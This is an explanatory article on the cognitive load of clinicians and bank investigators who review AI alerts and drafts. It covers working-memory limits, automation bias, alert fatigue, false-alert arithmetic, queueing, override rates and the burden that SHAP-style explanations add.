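# Cognitive overload in human review of AI outputs and accountability dashboards in hospitals and banks

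## What a human reviewer of AI output has to take in

In human review of AI output, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system has produced and then accepts, changes or rejects it. Hospitals use it for risk scores, scan readings and draft notes. Insurers use it for claims, and banks for suspicious payments and loan applications. The reviewer usually also has to answer for the result.

Human review of AI output works only as long as the reviewer has attention to spare. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory and attention. Cognitive overload occurs when that demand exceeds what a person can handle in the time available, so that they skip checks, slow down or check badly. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to AI reviewer, the "final filter" for the software's errors. It also warns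 that people are not always the effective and consistent reviewers this model assumes.

### A doctor and an investigator

Two invented but ordinary cases give an idea of the work.

A hospital doctor opens the record of a woman who had bowel surgery two days ago. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has scored her risk at 68 out of 100, above the ward's alert threshold of 60. The score comes with an explanation, which is information given alongside an AI output as reasons for it. This one lists a fast heart rate, a raised white cell count and one low blood pressure reading, each with a bar showing its weight. The doctor knows that surgery alone can raise the first two. Another tab holds a note from an ambient AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The draft includes the line "no abdominal pain", but the doctor remembers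 the patient wincing. A side panel shows that one in eight of the model's recent alerts on the ward turned out to be sepsis. That figure is the model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly.

A bank investigator opens an alert on a payment of £9,400 from a small building firm to a foreign company it has never paid before. The model's score is 0.87. The listed reasons are a new payee, an unusual amount and several cash deposits in the same week. To judge them, she needs the account history, the firm's earlier alerts and whatever she can find out about the payee. She then fills in an audit form, and information from it may go into an accountability dashboard. This dashboard displays AI performance, reviewer actions or compliance records so that someone can answer for how the bank uses the system.

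| | Hospital doctor | Bank investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Score, threshold, three weighted reasons, draft note, performance panel | Payment, score, reasons, account history, earlier alerts, payee records |
| Remember | What the patient said and how she looked; which signs surgery explains | The firm's normal pattern; dates and amounts from screens already closed |
| Compare | Score with bedside findings; draft with the conversation | Listed reasons with innocent accounts of the same facts |
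| Record | Action taken, reason for dismissing the alert, corrections to the note | Decision, grounds, evidence consulted |

Doctors already had to examine the patient, and someone already had to write the note. With AI, the reviewer must also decide how far to trust a number and check a written account of a conversation against their own memory of it. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who use scribes may remember less about their patients, citing the generation effect, the finding that people retain information better when they produce it themselves.

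### Working memory and cognitive load theory

Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, is small. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four chunks, or meaningful groups of items. Capacity also varies with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall around eight digits or six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. For diagnostic work, Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, gives a capacity of four to five items, which fade within 10 to 20 seconds unless the clinician rehearses them. Interruptions and competing findings displace them sooner.

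On that count, the doctor's case is over the limit before she reaches the draft note. Yet experienced doctors deal with such cases all day. Cognitive load theory, which emerged from educational psychology in the 1980s, offers an explanation. Its main proponents, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, argue in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (2019) that the limits apply to new information and effectively vanish for organised knowledge retrieved from long-term memory. Their example is the printed word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in as one element and a beginner has to assemble from many interacting squiggles. Likewise, a surgeon of twenty years may see "second day after bowel surgery, numbers as expected" where a new doctor sees six separate facts. The load a screen places on a reviewer therefore depends on what the reviewer already knows as well as on what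 the screen shows.

The theory separates the demand of the task from the demand of its presentation. Intrinsic load depends on how many elements a person must consider together and on what that person already knows; only a different task or a more expert person changes it. Extraneous load comes from the way the information is laid out and the steps the procedure requires. Whether three abnormal signs in this patient add up to sepsis is an intrinsic matter. Having to carry a blood pressure reading in one's head from one tab to the next is extraneous, and a better layout would remove it. (Older versions of the theory count a third type, germane load, the effort of learning itself. Greengrass keeps it, while Sweller and colleagues now treat it as working memory that goes to the task instead of to the clutter.)

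Applying this theory to hospitals and banks calls for caution because it grew out of studies of students learning subjects such as algebra, and a reviewer clearing a queue isn't there to learn. Sweller and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the early experiments did not try to measure load directly. Researchers counted it as support for the theory when a teaching method improved learning as predicted. Distinguishing the task from its presentation still helps identify what a redesign could fix, but a hospital can't use that distinction to work out how many alerts a doctor can handle.

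### Verification burden

In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) use the term "verification burden" for the cognitive effort of reviewing an AI output, validating it and reconciling it with one's own clinical judgment. They regard this effort as inherent in supervising an AI system, so not all of the load of review is extraneous load that design could remove.

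Suppose the doctor had a perfect screen, on which clicking "no abdominal pain" played the relevant seconds of the recording. Finding the evidence would take almost no time, but she would still have to listen, decide whether "it's fine, really" from a wincing patient amounts to a denial of pain, and correct the note if it doesn't. The investigator's task is harder, because no link leads to the true purpose of a payment.

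The burden of review probably depends on how much evidence lies behind an output and how long the reviewer would have needed to do the work from scratch. It also depends on the type of output. With a draft, the reviewer edits a finished text, and Gong and colleagues caution that reviewers can accept polished prose without evaluating it critically. With an alert, the reviewer has to establish, at the moment of decision, whether a single claim is true. There is little evidence on the size of the burden. In their review of clinician workload, Gong and colleagues found that none of the 21 included studies had measured verification burden with a validated instrument.

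### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that checking a machine might be harder than it looks is much older than current AI. The classic statement of it is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about process plants and flight decks.

Bainbridge argues that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks with little planned support. The main task left is monitoring the automatic system. Citing vigilance experiments, she argues that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A bank's audit form has the same weakness, since a reviewer can complete it without noticing what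 it records.

Bainbridge calls monitoring an automatic system's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. The plant installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, who now has to check that it does the job well. If the decisions follow fully specified rules, the computer applies them faster and across more dimensions than a person can follow in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis the operator can approve it.

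Operators of automated systems lose skills and knowledge through lack of use. They also lose their feel for the current situation, which manual operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. An operator who has to step in quickly must therefore decide with minimal information. People who review AI output are often in this position with every new case, because they know little about the situation when the alert arrives.

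She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help than without it. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to wards and banks. The half-hour limit concerns sources on which almost nothing happens, whereas many alert queues have too much happening. Bainbridge anticipated this problem too, recommending alarms for rare events but warning that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. The reviewer's task is also not always impossible in Bainbridge's sense. The doctor can press on the patient's abdomen, which the model cannot do, so she has independent grounds for disagreeing. The investigator has fewer such grounds and may never learn whether she was right. The argument is strongest where the reviewer has the same data as the model, less time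 and no later feedback.

### How researchers measure the load

The usual instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX. According to NASA, Sandra Hart developed it at the agency's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six scales, here with the gist of the questions in *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload*, a study of physicians:

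- Mental demand: how much thinking and perceiving did the task require?
- Physical demand: how much physical activity?
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure did you feel?
- Performance: how successful were you, and how satisfied are you with that?
- Effort: how hard did you have to work to reach that level?
- Frustration: how irritated, stressed and annoyed did you feel?

Each rating runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the weighted version, the person also picks which scale mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. The raw version averages the six ratings.

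The choice between raw and weighted scores matters because desk work scores low on physical demand almost by definition, and the raw average gives that scale the same weight as the others. Suppose a reviewer rates mental demand 80, physical demand 10, temporal demand 70, performance 30, effort 60 and frustration 50. The raw score is 50. If the reviewer picks mental demand in five of the paired comparisons, temporal demand in four, effort in three, frustration in two, performance in one and physical demand in none, the weighted score is 66.

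None of the six questions in the NASA Task Load Index is about checking. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* explains that three of the scales concern the demands on the person and three concern how the person copes. The performance scale records the person's own opinion, and good performance is scored at the low end, so a reviewer who has missed an error but feels fine about the session lowers the workload score.

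Other measures avoid self-report but have their own problems. Task time is easy to collect because the software already logs it, but a short review can come from an expert or from someone who didn't look. Eye tracking records where the gaze rests and for how long, and some researchers count blinks. Its value depends on the task. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017), a study with pilots in mind, found no significant correlations on a communications task that made fewer visual demands. Error detection is the most relevant measure. Researchers plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. They need to know the right answers in advance, which is easy in a laboratory but often impossible in a bank.

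These measures can contradict one another. A reviewer who stops checking the AI's output will report less effort and time pressure and finish sooner, so the software looks successful when judged by questionnaires and completion times. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes something close to this in an experiment by Ong and colleagues, in which clinicians worked through hard eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, their confidence rose and their self-rated burden fell, even when a correct answer changed to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, the clinicians gained unjustified confidence.

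Direct measures of checking behaviour don't always agree. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, warned one group that the system made errors. In the first task, that group spent an average of 121 seconds on the system's second level of information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group, yet it clicked more often there and stayed longer on the detail pages. The warning therefore seems harmful if checking is measured by total time but helpful if it is measured by clicks. With about 30 people per group and very wide variation within each, the averages are weak evidence about the effect of warnings, but they are a good reason not to treat time alone as evidence of care.

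In other cases, reported load rises while accuracy holds steady, because people work harder to maintain it. A manager who watches only the error count would miss the increase.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet* discusses hiring software and quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues are a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias includes two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when the doctor starts treatment based only on the score of 68. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the score had been 20, perhaps nobody would have gone to look at the patient.

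*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment from 2017, found both errors among participants who used prescribing software. It also found that correct alerts cut prescribing errors dramatically, so switching the alerts off would have lost that benefit. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made the bias worse. This seems at odds with AHRQ's statement that people over-rely on automation particularly under time pressure or high workload. Interruptions are not the same as time pressure, and one experiment doesn't settle the question, but the link between load and automation bias is less certain than that statement suggests. The bias also occurs with newer systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians with a state-of-the-art language model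 showed it in their diagnostic reasoning.

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have seen many that are irrelevant, repeated or false. It leads reviewers to dismiss too much, whereas automation bias leads them to accept too much. A tired doctor can do both within a minute, dismissing a sepsis alert and signing a draft note unread. In each case the doctor relies on a general rule ("it's usually wrong", "it's usually right") instead of looking at the patient. The rule may even be accurate. If one alert in eight on a ward is real, a doctor who dismisses every alert is right seven times out of eight but misses every case of sepsis that the model found.

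For the same reason, a count of overrides (decisions to dismiss or depart from an AI output) is little use by itself for judging a reviewer. A perfect reviewer on that ward would override about 88% of alerts, and so would one who dismissed seven in eight at random. Raising the alert threshold is the obvious way to reduce alert fatigue, but it works against efforts to reduce automation bias. Doctors get fewer false alarms, but more sick patients get no alert, and those are the cases where omission errors occur.

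## How alerts overload a review queue

Alerts overload a reviewer when checking them takes longer than the time available. The number of alerts depends on how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones, and the share that are true depends heavily on how rare the condition is. A model with high measured accuracy can therefore give a ward more false alarms than its staff can check.

### Why most alerts about a rare condition are false

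Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. Together they determine the positive predictive value:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The formula divides the rate of true alerts by the rate of all alerts, true and false.

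Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, 1% of whom have sepsis. It flags 8 of the 10 patients who have sepsis and 99 of the 990 who don't. The model has classified about 90% of the patients correctly, but only 8 of the 107 alerts the reviewer receives are true, a positive predictive value of about 7.5%.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Minutes of review at 5 per alert |
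|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 535 |
| Sensitivity 90% instead of 80% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 540 |
| Specificity 95% instead of 90% | 8 | about 50 | 14% | about 290 |
| Prevalence 5% instead of 1% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 675 |
| Prevalence 0.34% instead of 1% | about 3 | about 100 | 2.7% | about 510 |

Catching more of the patients with sepsis barely changes the reviewer's workload, because so few patients have it. Specificity matters far more, since halving the false alarm rate nearly halves the number of alerts. If a hospital moves the same model to a department where sepsis is rarer, the reviewer gets almost as many alerts, but far fewer of them are true.

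The invented model is slightly better than the average real one. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis from April 2026, pooled 98 AI models and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 85%. At 1% prevalence, a model with those values would produce about 156 alerts per 1,000 patients, and 5% of the alerts would be true. The results varied so much between studies that the averages are a poor guide to any single model.

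The 0.34% in the table comes from *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which counted 1,114 cases of sepsis in 331,061 visits to two children's emergency departments. When sepsis is this rare, even a strong model sends mostly false alerts. Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models that ranked a child who would develop sepsis above one who would not more than 92% of the time. With thresholds low enough to catch most cases, these models triggered 45 to 68 evaluations for each child who developed sepsis.

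Published values can also overstate a model's performance because of how researchers count. A hospital model rescores the same patient repeatedly during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), examined 31,951 hospital stays scored by the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into a widely used record system. Counting each patient once, by the highest score before sepsis began, gave a positive predictive value of 14.5%. Counting every score gave 4%. The lower figure is closer to what a reviewer sees if each threshold crossing triggers a new alert, and the higher figure is closer if the hospital mutes repeats.

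Whether an alert counts as true can depend on how the condition is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on 198,494 patient encounters and found that its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were true, changed with the definition of sepsis. A doctor may therefore be right to dismiss an alert under one accepted definition but wrong under another.

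### When the work exceeds the time

The 107 alerts in the example take 535 minutes to review at five minutes each. A reviewer with six hours, or 360 minutes, can either spend five minutes each on 72 alerts and leave 35 unread, or read them all and spend about 3.4 minutes on each, about a third less.

Utilisation is the work arriving divided by the capacity to do it. Here it is 535/360, or 149%. Above 100%, the backlog keeps growing unless something else changes. A reviewer who spent the full five minutes on every alert would be 175 alerts behind after five such days, and a sepsis alert left over from Monday would be useless by Friday. The same calculation applies to money-laundering alerts in a bank and to the alarms that monitoring software raises about a model's performance.

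Raising specificity to 95% would bring utilisation down to about 80%. Queues still form below 100% utilisation because alerts arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, the mean number of cases waiting or under review is u/(1 − u), where u is the utilisation. That is 4 cases at 80% and 19 at 95%. For a reviewer who averages five minutes per case, moving from 80% to 95% means 11.4 alerts an hour instead of 9.6, but the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review rises from 25 minutes to 100.

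The formula follows from the chance of finding exactly n cases in the system, which is (1 − u) × uⁿ. Averaging n over those chances gives u/(1 − u). The reviewer is idle for a fraction 1 − u of the time. At 95% utilisation that is only 5%, so she has very little spare time to catch up after a burst of alerts.

The model makes several assumptions:

- Alerts arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
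- Review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- One person does all the reviewing, and no case leaves the queue unreviewed.
- The system has been running long enough for the averages to settle.

Hospitals break all of these assumptions. Alerts bunch together during ward rounds, which lengthens queues, while sharing a queue with colleagues shortens it. At 95% utilisation, a six-hour shift is far too short for the averages to settle, so 19 is a warning about the trend, not a forecast for any particular afternoon.

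A bigger problem is that the model's reviewer works at a fixed pace, while real reviewers speed up as the queue grows. Many hospital alerts also never wait in a queue, because they open over the doctor's screen and block it until the doctor responds. The doctor deals with the alert in a second or two while other work waits. This kind of overload leaves no backlog for a manager to see, and shows up, if at all, in how quickly and how often doctors dismiss alerts.

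### Override rates in hospitals

Reviews that give a general override rate for clinical alerts tend to repeat old numbers. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, gives a range of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%, citing a study by Phansalkar and colleagues. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* gives the same range for drug safety alerts in general, citing van der Sijs and colleagues. Two independent counts are unlikely to have produced the same range, so both papers are probably repeating one older figure. A January 2026 study of allergy warnings, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, cites rates above 90%, also from earlier work. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, not AI models.

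Newer data from a single alert look different. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings. The override rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. The overall rate stayed between 34% and 40% each year from 2020 to 2024.

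*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's AI sepsis model in 2023. Staff did not necessarily override the other 87%, since a doctor can read an alert and act on it without clicking to acknowledge it.

A high override rate may reflect false alerts, as on the invented ward where only one alert in eight was real. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists other legitimate reasons to override an alert, including duplicate messages, known exceptions and bad timing in the workflow. Some alerts also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant for doctors admitting a patient to hospital but also appeared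 when an outpatient clinician opened the record, where the only sensible response was to override it.

The painkiller warnings suggest that doctors were using some judgment. The published counts imply that doctors overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% when the patient had not. They also overrode a smaller share of warnings for patients with the slowest metabolism (30%) than for those with a milder version of the problem (39%). If doctors had dismissed the alerts without reading them, these rates would have been closer together. Some overrides may still have been wrong, because a drug that caused no trouble last year can do harm now. Checking this would require comparing each override with what happened to the patient.

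### Timing, role and time pressure

Clicks show little about what it is like to receive an alert. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. They recruited through mailing lists, training sessions and professional contacts, and had no system logs to compare with the doctors' accounts. As far as the researchers knew, none of the alerts came from AI.

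Many of the complaints were about timing. An alert that appears when a doctor opens a chart interrupts whatever the doctor opened it to do. One doctor dismissed reminders about resuscitation plans because he or she had not opened the record to update the plan. Doctors also reported more fatigue at the start of a shift, when they did not yet know enough about the patients to respond, and at the end, when unfinished work had piled up.

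AI models can also raise alerts after doctors already suspect a problem. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 63% when researchers restricted the data to the period before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Part of the model's apparent skill came from signs in the data that doctors already suspected sepsis. An alert about a patient whom the doctor is already treating for sepsis may count as correct in an evaluation, but the doctor still has to dismiss it.

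Relevance to the doctor's role also mattered. Newton and colleagues found that doctors gave low priority to alerts sent to a whole team, because no particular person was responsible for acting on them. Junior doctors clicked past warnings about drugs that a senior had told them to prescribe. One doctor, however, was grateful for alerts about discharge medicines, for which he or she was legally responsible. Doctors often dismissed even the alerts that fitted their responsibilities, but did not find them tiring.

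Time pressure affected even doctors who normally had no trouble with alerts. One said fatigue came in waves when tasks had built up. Another had received as many as ten alerts in a single encounter and could not tell which were worth stopping for. Doctors also received pages, emails, phone calls and WhatsApp messages, so a hospital that counts only the alerts in its record system will underestimate the load. A third doctor said that an alert arriving while they were holding six pieces of information in mind might make them forget two, which is roughly consistent with research on working memory.

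Newton and colleagues identify three things called alert fatigue. Doctors may fail to notice an alert, they may recognise its type and dismiss it unread, or they may read it properly and find the effort draining. Only the last consistently felt like fatigue. Several doctors regarded quick dismissal as efficient, and the researchers suggest that it may protect people from overload. This is a problem for questionnaires that measure alert fatigue, because the doctors most likely to miss something important may report feeling fine.

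### Too many alerts, or too many false ones?

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is that the number of alerts, more than their quality, uses up the reviewer's attention. The other is that reviewers learn that a particular alert is usually wrong and stop reading it.

The two views predict different behaviour. Suppose a nurse gets 40 alerts a shift on one ward, half of them true, and eight a shift on another, where on average one in twenty is true. If volume is the cause, she should respond worse on the first ward and recover on a quiet night. If learned distrust is the cause, she should respond worse on the second, and a quiet night should make no difference. The remedies differ too. Removing accurate alerts would help if volume were the cause, but it would deepen distrust, because a larger share of the remaining alerts would be false.

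If alerts are independent and have a positive predictive value of 7.5%, about one reviewer in five will see no true alert among the first twenty. At the rates the Children's Hospital Association describes, around two in three would see none. These reviewers can easily learn to distrust the system because they have no evidence from their own work that it ever finds anything.

Evidence for the volume explanation is weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, cites a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. In that study, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. The study collected data at a single point in time and relied partly on the nurses' own reports. Wards with more alerts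 may also have worse ones, so the differences may not be due to volume alone.

The junior doctors' accounts mostly suggest distrust. They typically became fatigued with particular types of alert, and one compared constant repetition to the boy who cried wolf. They described a large number of alerts as a problem only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several came at once. Some doctors, however, became suspicious of alerts in general. Distrust could also ease after a doctor made a mistake. The doctor might start reading alerts again, then gradually go back to clicking through them once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

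*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues as evidence that clinicians pay less attention to each alert as the number per encounter rises. Newton and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that total volume is rarely the cause by itself. The two readings are compatible if the number of alerts per encounter matters, rather than the number per day.

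Hospital data rarely separate the effects of crowding from those of learned distrust, because most alerts are false. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant by a later count. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and acceptance improved. The remaining alerts were presumably better as well as fewer, so either cause could explain the improvement. A proper test would keep the number of alerts constant while varying how many are true, and then do the reverse. Until someone runs it, the most plausible reading is that clinicians miss alerts in busy hours because too many arrive at once, and leave some unread in quiet hours because they have learned to distrust them. Removing false alerts should reduce both problems.

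### Workload with alerts and with decision aids

Few researchers have measured how AI alerts affect the workload of the people who receive them. Kandaswamy and colleagues (2025) did so for an AI sepsis model in a paediatric emergency department, with 40 doctors, nurses and other clinicians. According to Gong and colleagues, the average score on the full six-scale NASA Task Load Index rose from 43 before the model to 57 after it. Staff rated their trust in the model at 3.8 out of 5, so outright disbelief is unlikely to explain the increase.

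A rise of 14 points is large. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* cites a meta-analysis in which the middle half of scores from medical studies were between 39 and 61, so the staff went from near the bottom of that range to near the top. Gong and colleagues treat ten points as the smallest difference that matters. But this was a small before-and-after comparison, and a busier season or a staff shortage could explain part of the change.

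Gong and colleagues suggest that verification burden and alert fatigue caused the increase, but the questionnaire does not measure the work of checking an alert separately from that of acting on it. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short team discussion of the patient. If Kandaswamy's department worked similarly, each false alert took up several people's time.

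Some of that extra work may be worth doing. In the vendor model's evaluation, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the alert was introduced. They also received antibiotics about ten minutes sooner, though that result was borderline, and the fall in deaths from 6% to 4% could have been due to chance. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which sepsis alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. A hospital could reasonably accept many false alarms for a benefit of that size if it also gave staff time to answer them.

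Earlier decision support sometimes lowered workload. Sanderson and colleagues (2023) had 44 doctors and nurses at an Australian children's hospital manage simulated cases of massive blood transfusion, once with a computer aid and once with paper guidance. Workload averaged 57.1 with the aid and 64.5 with paper. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than the ten points that Gong and colleagues consider meaningful. Richardson and colleagues (2019) tested a mobile guideline tool called PedsGuide in simulations with 32 paediatric physicians. In their results table, Gong and colleagues list mental demand as 6.34 with the tool and 11.8 in the comparison, but in their discussion they write that it improved adherence to guidelines "without lowering mental workload". Because these statements conflict, Sanderson's more modest result is safer to rely on.

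These tools probably differ from the sepsis alert in when clinicians use them. A team treating a child who is bleeding heavily already has a patient and a decision to make, and the aid leaves them less to remember and calculate. A sepsis alert gives the team another patient to assess, and in a children's emergency department that patient usually doesn't have sepsis.

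## What explanations add to the reviewer's work

The sepsis alert in the invented ward case came with three reasons, and the doctor had to read those too. Developers add explanations so that a reviewer can judge an output faster and reject it when it is wrong. Some evidence suggests that explanations make clinicians more willing to accept advice, and that they help people who struggle with the task on their own. Evidence that they help reviewers notice mistakes is much weaker. In one large set of experiments, people who could see a model's workings were often worse at noticing its mistakes.

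### What each form asks the reviewer to do

The best-known feature weights come from a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It divides the difference between a patient's score and the model's average score among the readings the model used. Suppose the average is 22, and a model that uses only heart rate and white cell count scores a patient at 50. If the software reveals the heart rate first, the score rises by 18, and the white cell count then adds 10. In the opposite order, the white cell count adds 8 and the heart rate then adds 20. SHAP averages each reading's contribution over the two orders, so the heart rate gets 19 points and the white cell count gets 9, which add up to the difference of 28.

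A bar of 19 points therefore shows part of the model's calculation. The reviewer still has to check the reading, decide whether it is abnormal for this patient and consider other causes. Cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts because they gave a quick overview, but several found the axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them. Participants also wanted the charts to include normal ranges, which readers otherwise have to remember.

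A heat map colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the model. The reviewer has to look at the same place on the plain image and decide whether anything is there and, if so, whether it is the disease the model named. A bright patch over a lung could mean pneumonia, a tumour or an old scar. The reviewer also has to check the uncoloured areas in case the model missed a lesion there.

Some explanations show earlier patients with similar cases and known diagnoses beside the current patient. Each is another image or record to study, and the reviewer has to decide whether the resemblance matters, since two scans can look alike because they came from the same machine.

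A confidence score is the quickest explanation to read, but it contains no evidence about the patient. To use it, the reviewer needs to know whether it is calibrated, meaning that the system is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%. Even a calibrated score can only help the reviewer decide how carefully to check the output.

Written reasons are easy to read, but the reviewer has to separate the facts from the inferences. For example, "Low blood pressure and a raised white cell count suggest sepsis" contains two facts that the doctor can look up and an inference that she has to judge. The sentence may also be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

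### Fifteen readings or three

Suppose the ward's sepsis model uses 15 readings and gives the average patient a score of 22. Its full SHAP chart for the woman who had bowel surgery might contain these contributions:

- Raising the score: heart rate (+16), white cell count (+13), low blood pressure (+11), breathing rate (+6), urine output (+5), temperature (+4), age (+4), creatinine (+3) and recent surgery (+3).
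- Lowering the score: lactate (−8), alertness (−4), platelets (−3), oxygen level (−2), bilirubin (−1) and blood sugar (−1).

They add up to 46, raising the score from 22 to 68. The three-reason summary includes only the heart rate, white cell count and blood pressure, which together are worth 40 points.

The doctor has three readings to check against the record with the summary and 15 with the chart. She may also ask whether one reading accounts for another, as surgery might account for a fast heart rate. Three readings make three possible pairs, while 15 make 105 (15 × 14 / 2). No doctor works through 105 pairs, and an experienced one will group some of the readings, such as urine output and creatinine, which are both signs of how the kidneys are doing. But there may still be more groups than the four or so items that working memory holds. At ten seconds a reading, the chart takes two minutes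 longer to check than the summary. Over the 107 alerts in the earlier example, that adds 214 minutes, more than half of a six-hour shift.

The summary saves that time by leaving out every reading that counts against sepsis. The most important is lactate, which tends to build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The patient's normal lactate result takes eight points off and has the fourth-longest bar on the chart. A doctor who sees three reasons for sepsis and none against may think the case is stronger than the model's calculation suggests. The summary also omits the patient's low urine output, which might be the sign that would persuade the doctor to act.

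The full chart is easy to misread. If the doctor attributes the heart rate and white cell count to surgery, they may subtract those two bars and get 39, well below the alert threshold. But the model might not give the same patient a 39 if those readings were normal. Each bar is an average over many orders of adding the inputs, and a normal heart rate would also have a bar, probably negative. Neither display includes the patient's wince, because the model had no record of it.

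### A breast cancer experiment with rising levels of explanation

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested what happens as a display gets fuller. They recruited 28 health professionals in the United States, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The participants judged ten images alone, then ten with each of four versions of an AI system whose overall accuracy was 81%. The versions came in this order:

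1. The system's classification, with no explanation.
2. The classification with a probability for each of the three diagnoses.
3. The same, with the suspected location of the tumour marked on the image.
4. The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked within the location.

After each set, participants rated their mental demand and stress on a five-point scale, using two questions from the NASA Task Load Index. Mental demand showed no statistically significant change. Compared with the bare classification, it was 0.04 points lower with probabilities, 0.18 lower with the tumour's location and 0.11 lower with the confidence areas. Rezaeian and colleagues write in their discussion that the most detailed version increased mental demand, but their table shows a slight decrease. Stress rose by 0.21 points with probabilities, 0.39 with the tumour's location and 0.21 with the confidence areas,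 and only the rise with the tumour's location was significant.

Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice could have hidden a rise in mental demand, and tiredness could have caused some of the stress. The sample of 28 people could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

To examine the effect of the system's confidence, the researchers then compared images shown without a probability with two other groups, those where the system displayed a top probability below 90% and those where it displayed one of 90% or above. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a difference at least that large if confidence had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

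| Outcome | Change with low confidence | Change with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
| Diagnostic accuracy | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |
| Time per diagnosis | +0.131 (p = 0.009) | −0.012 (p = 0.818) |

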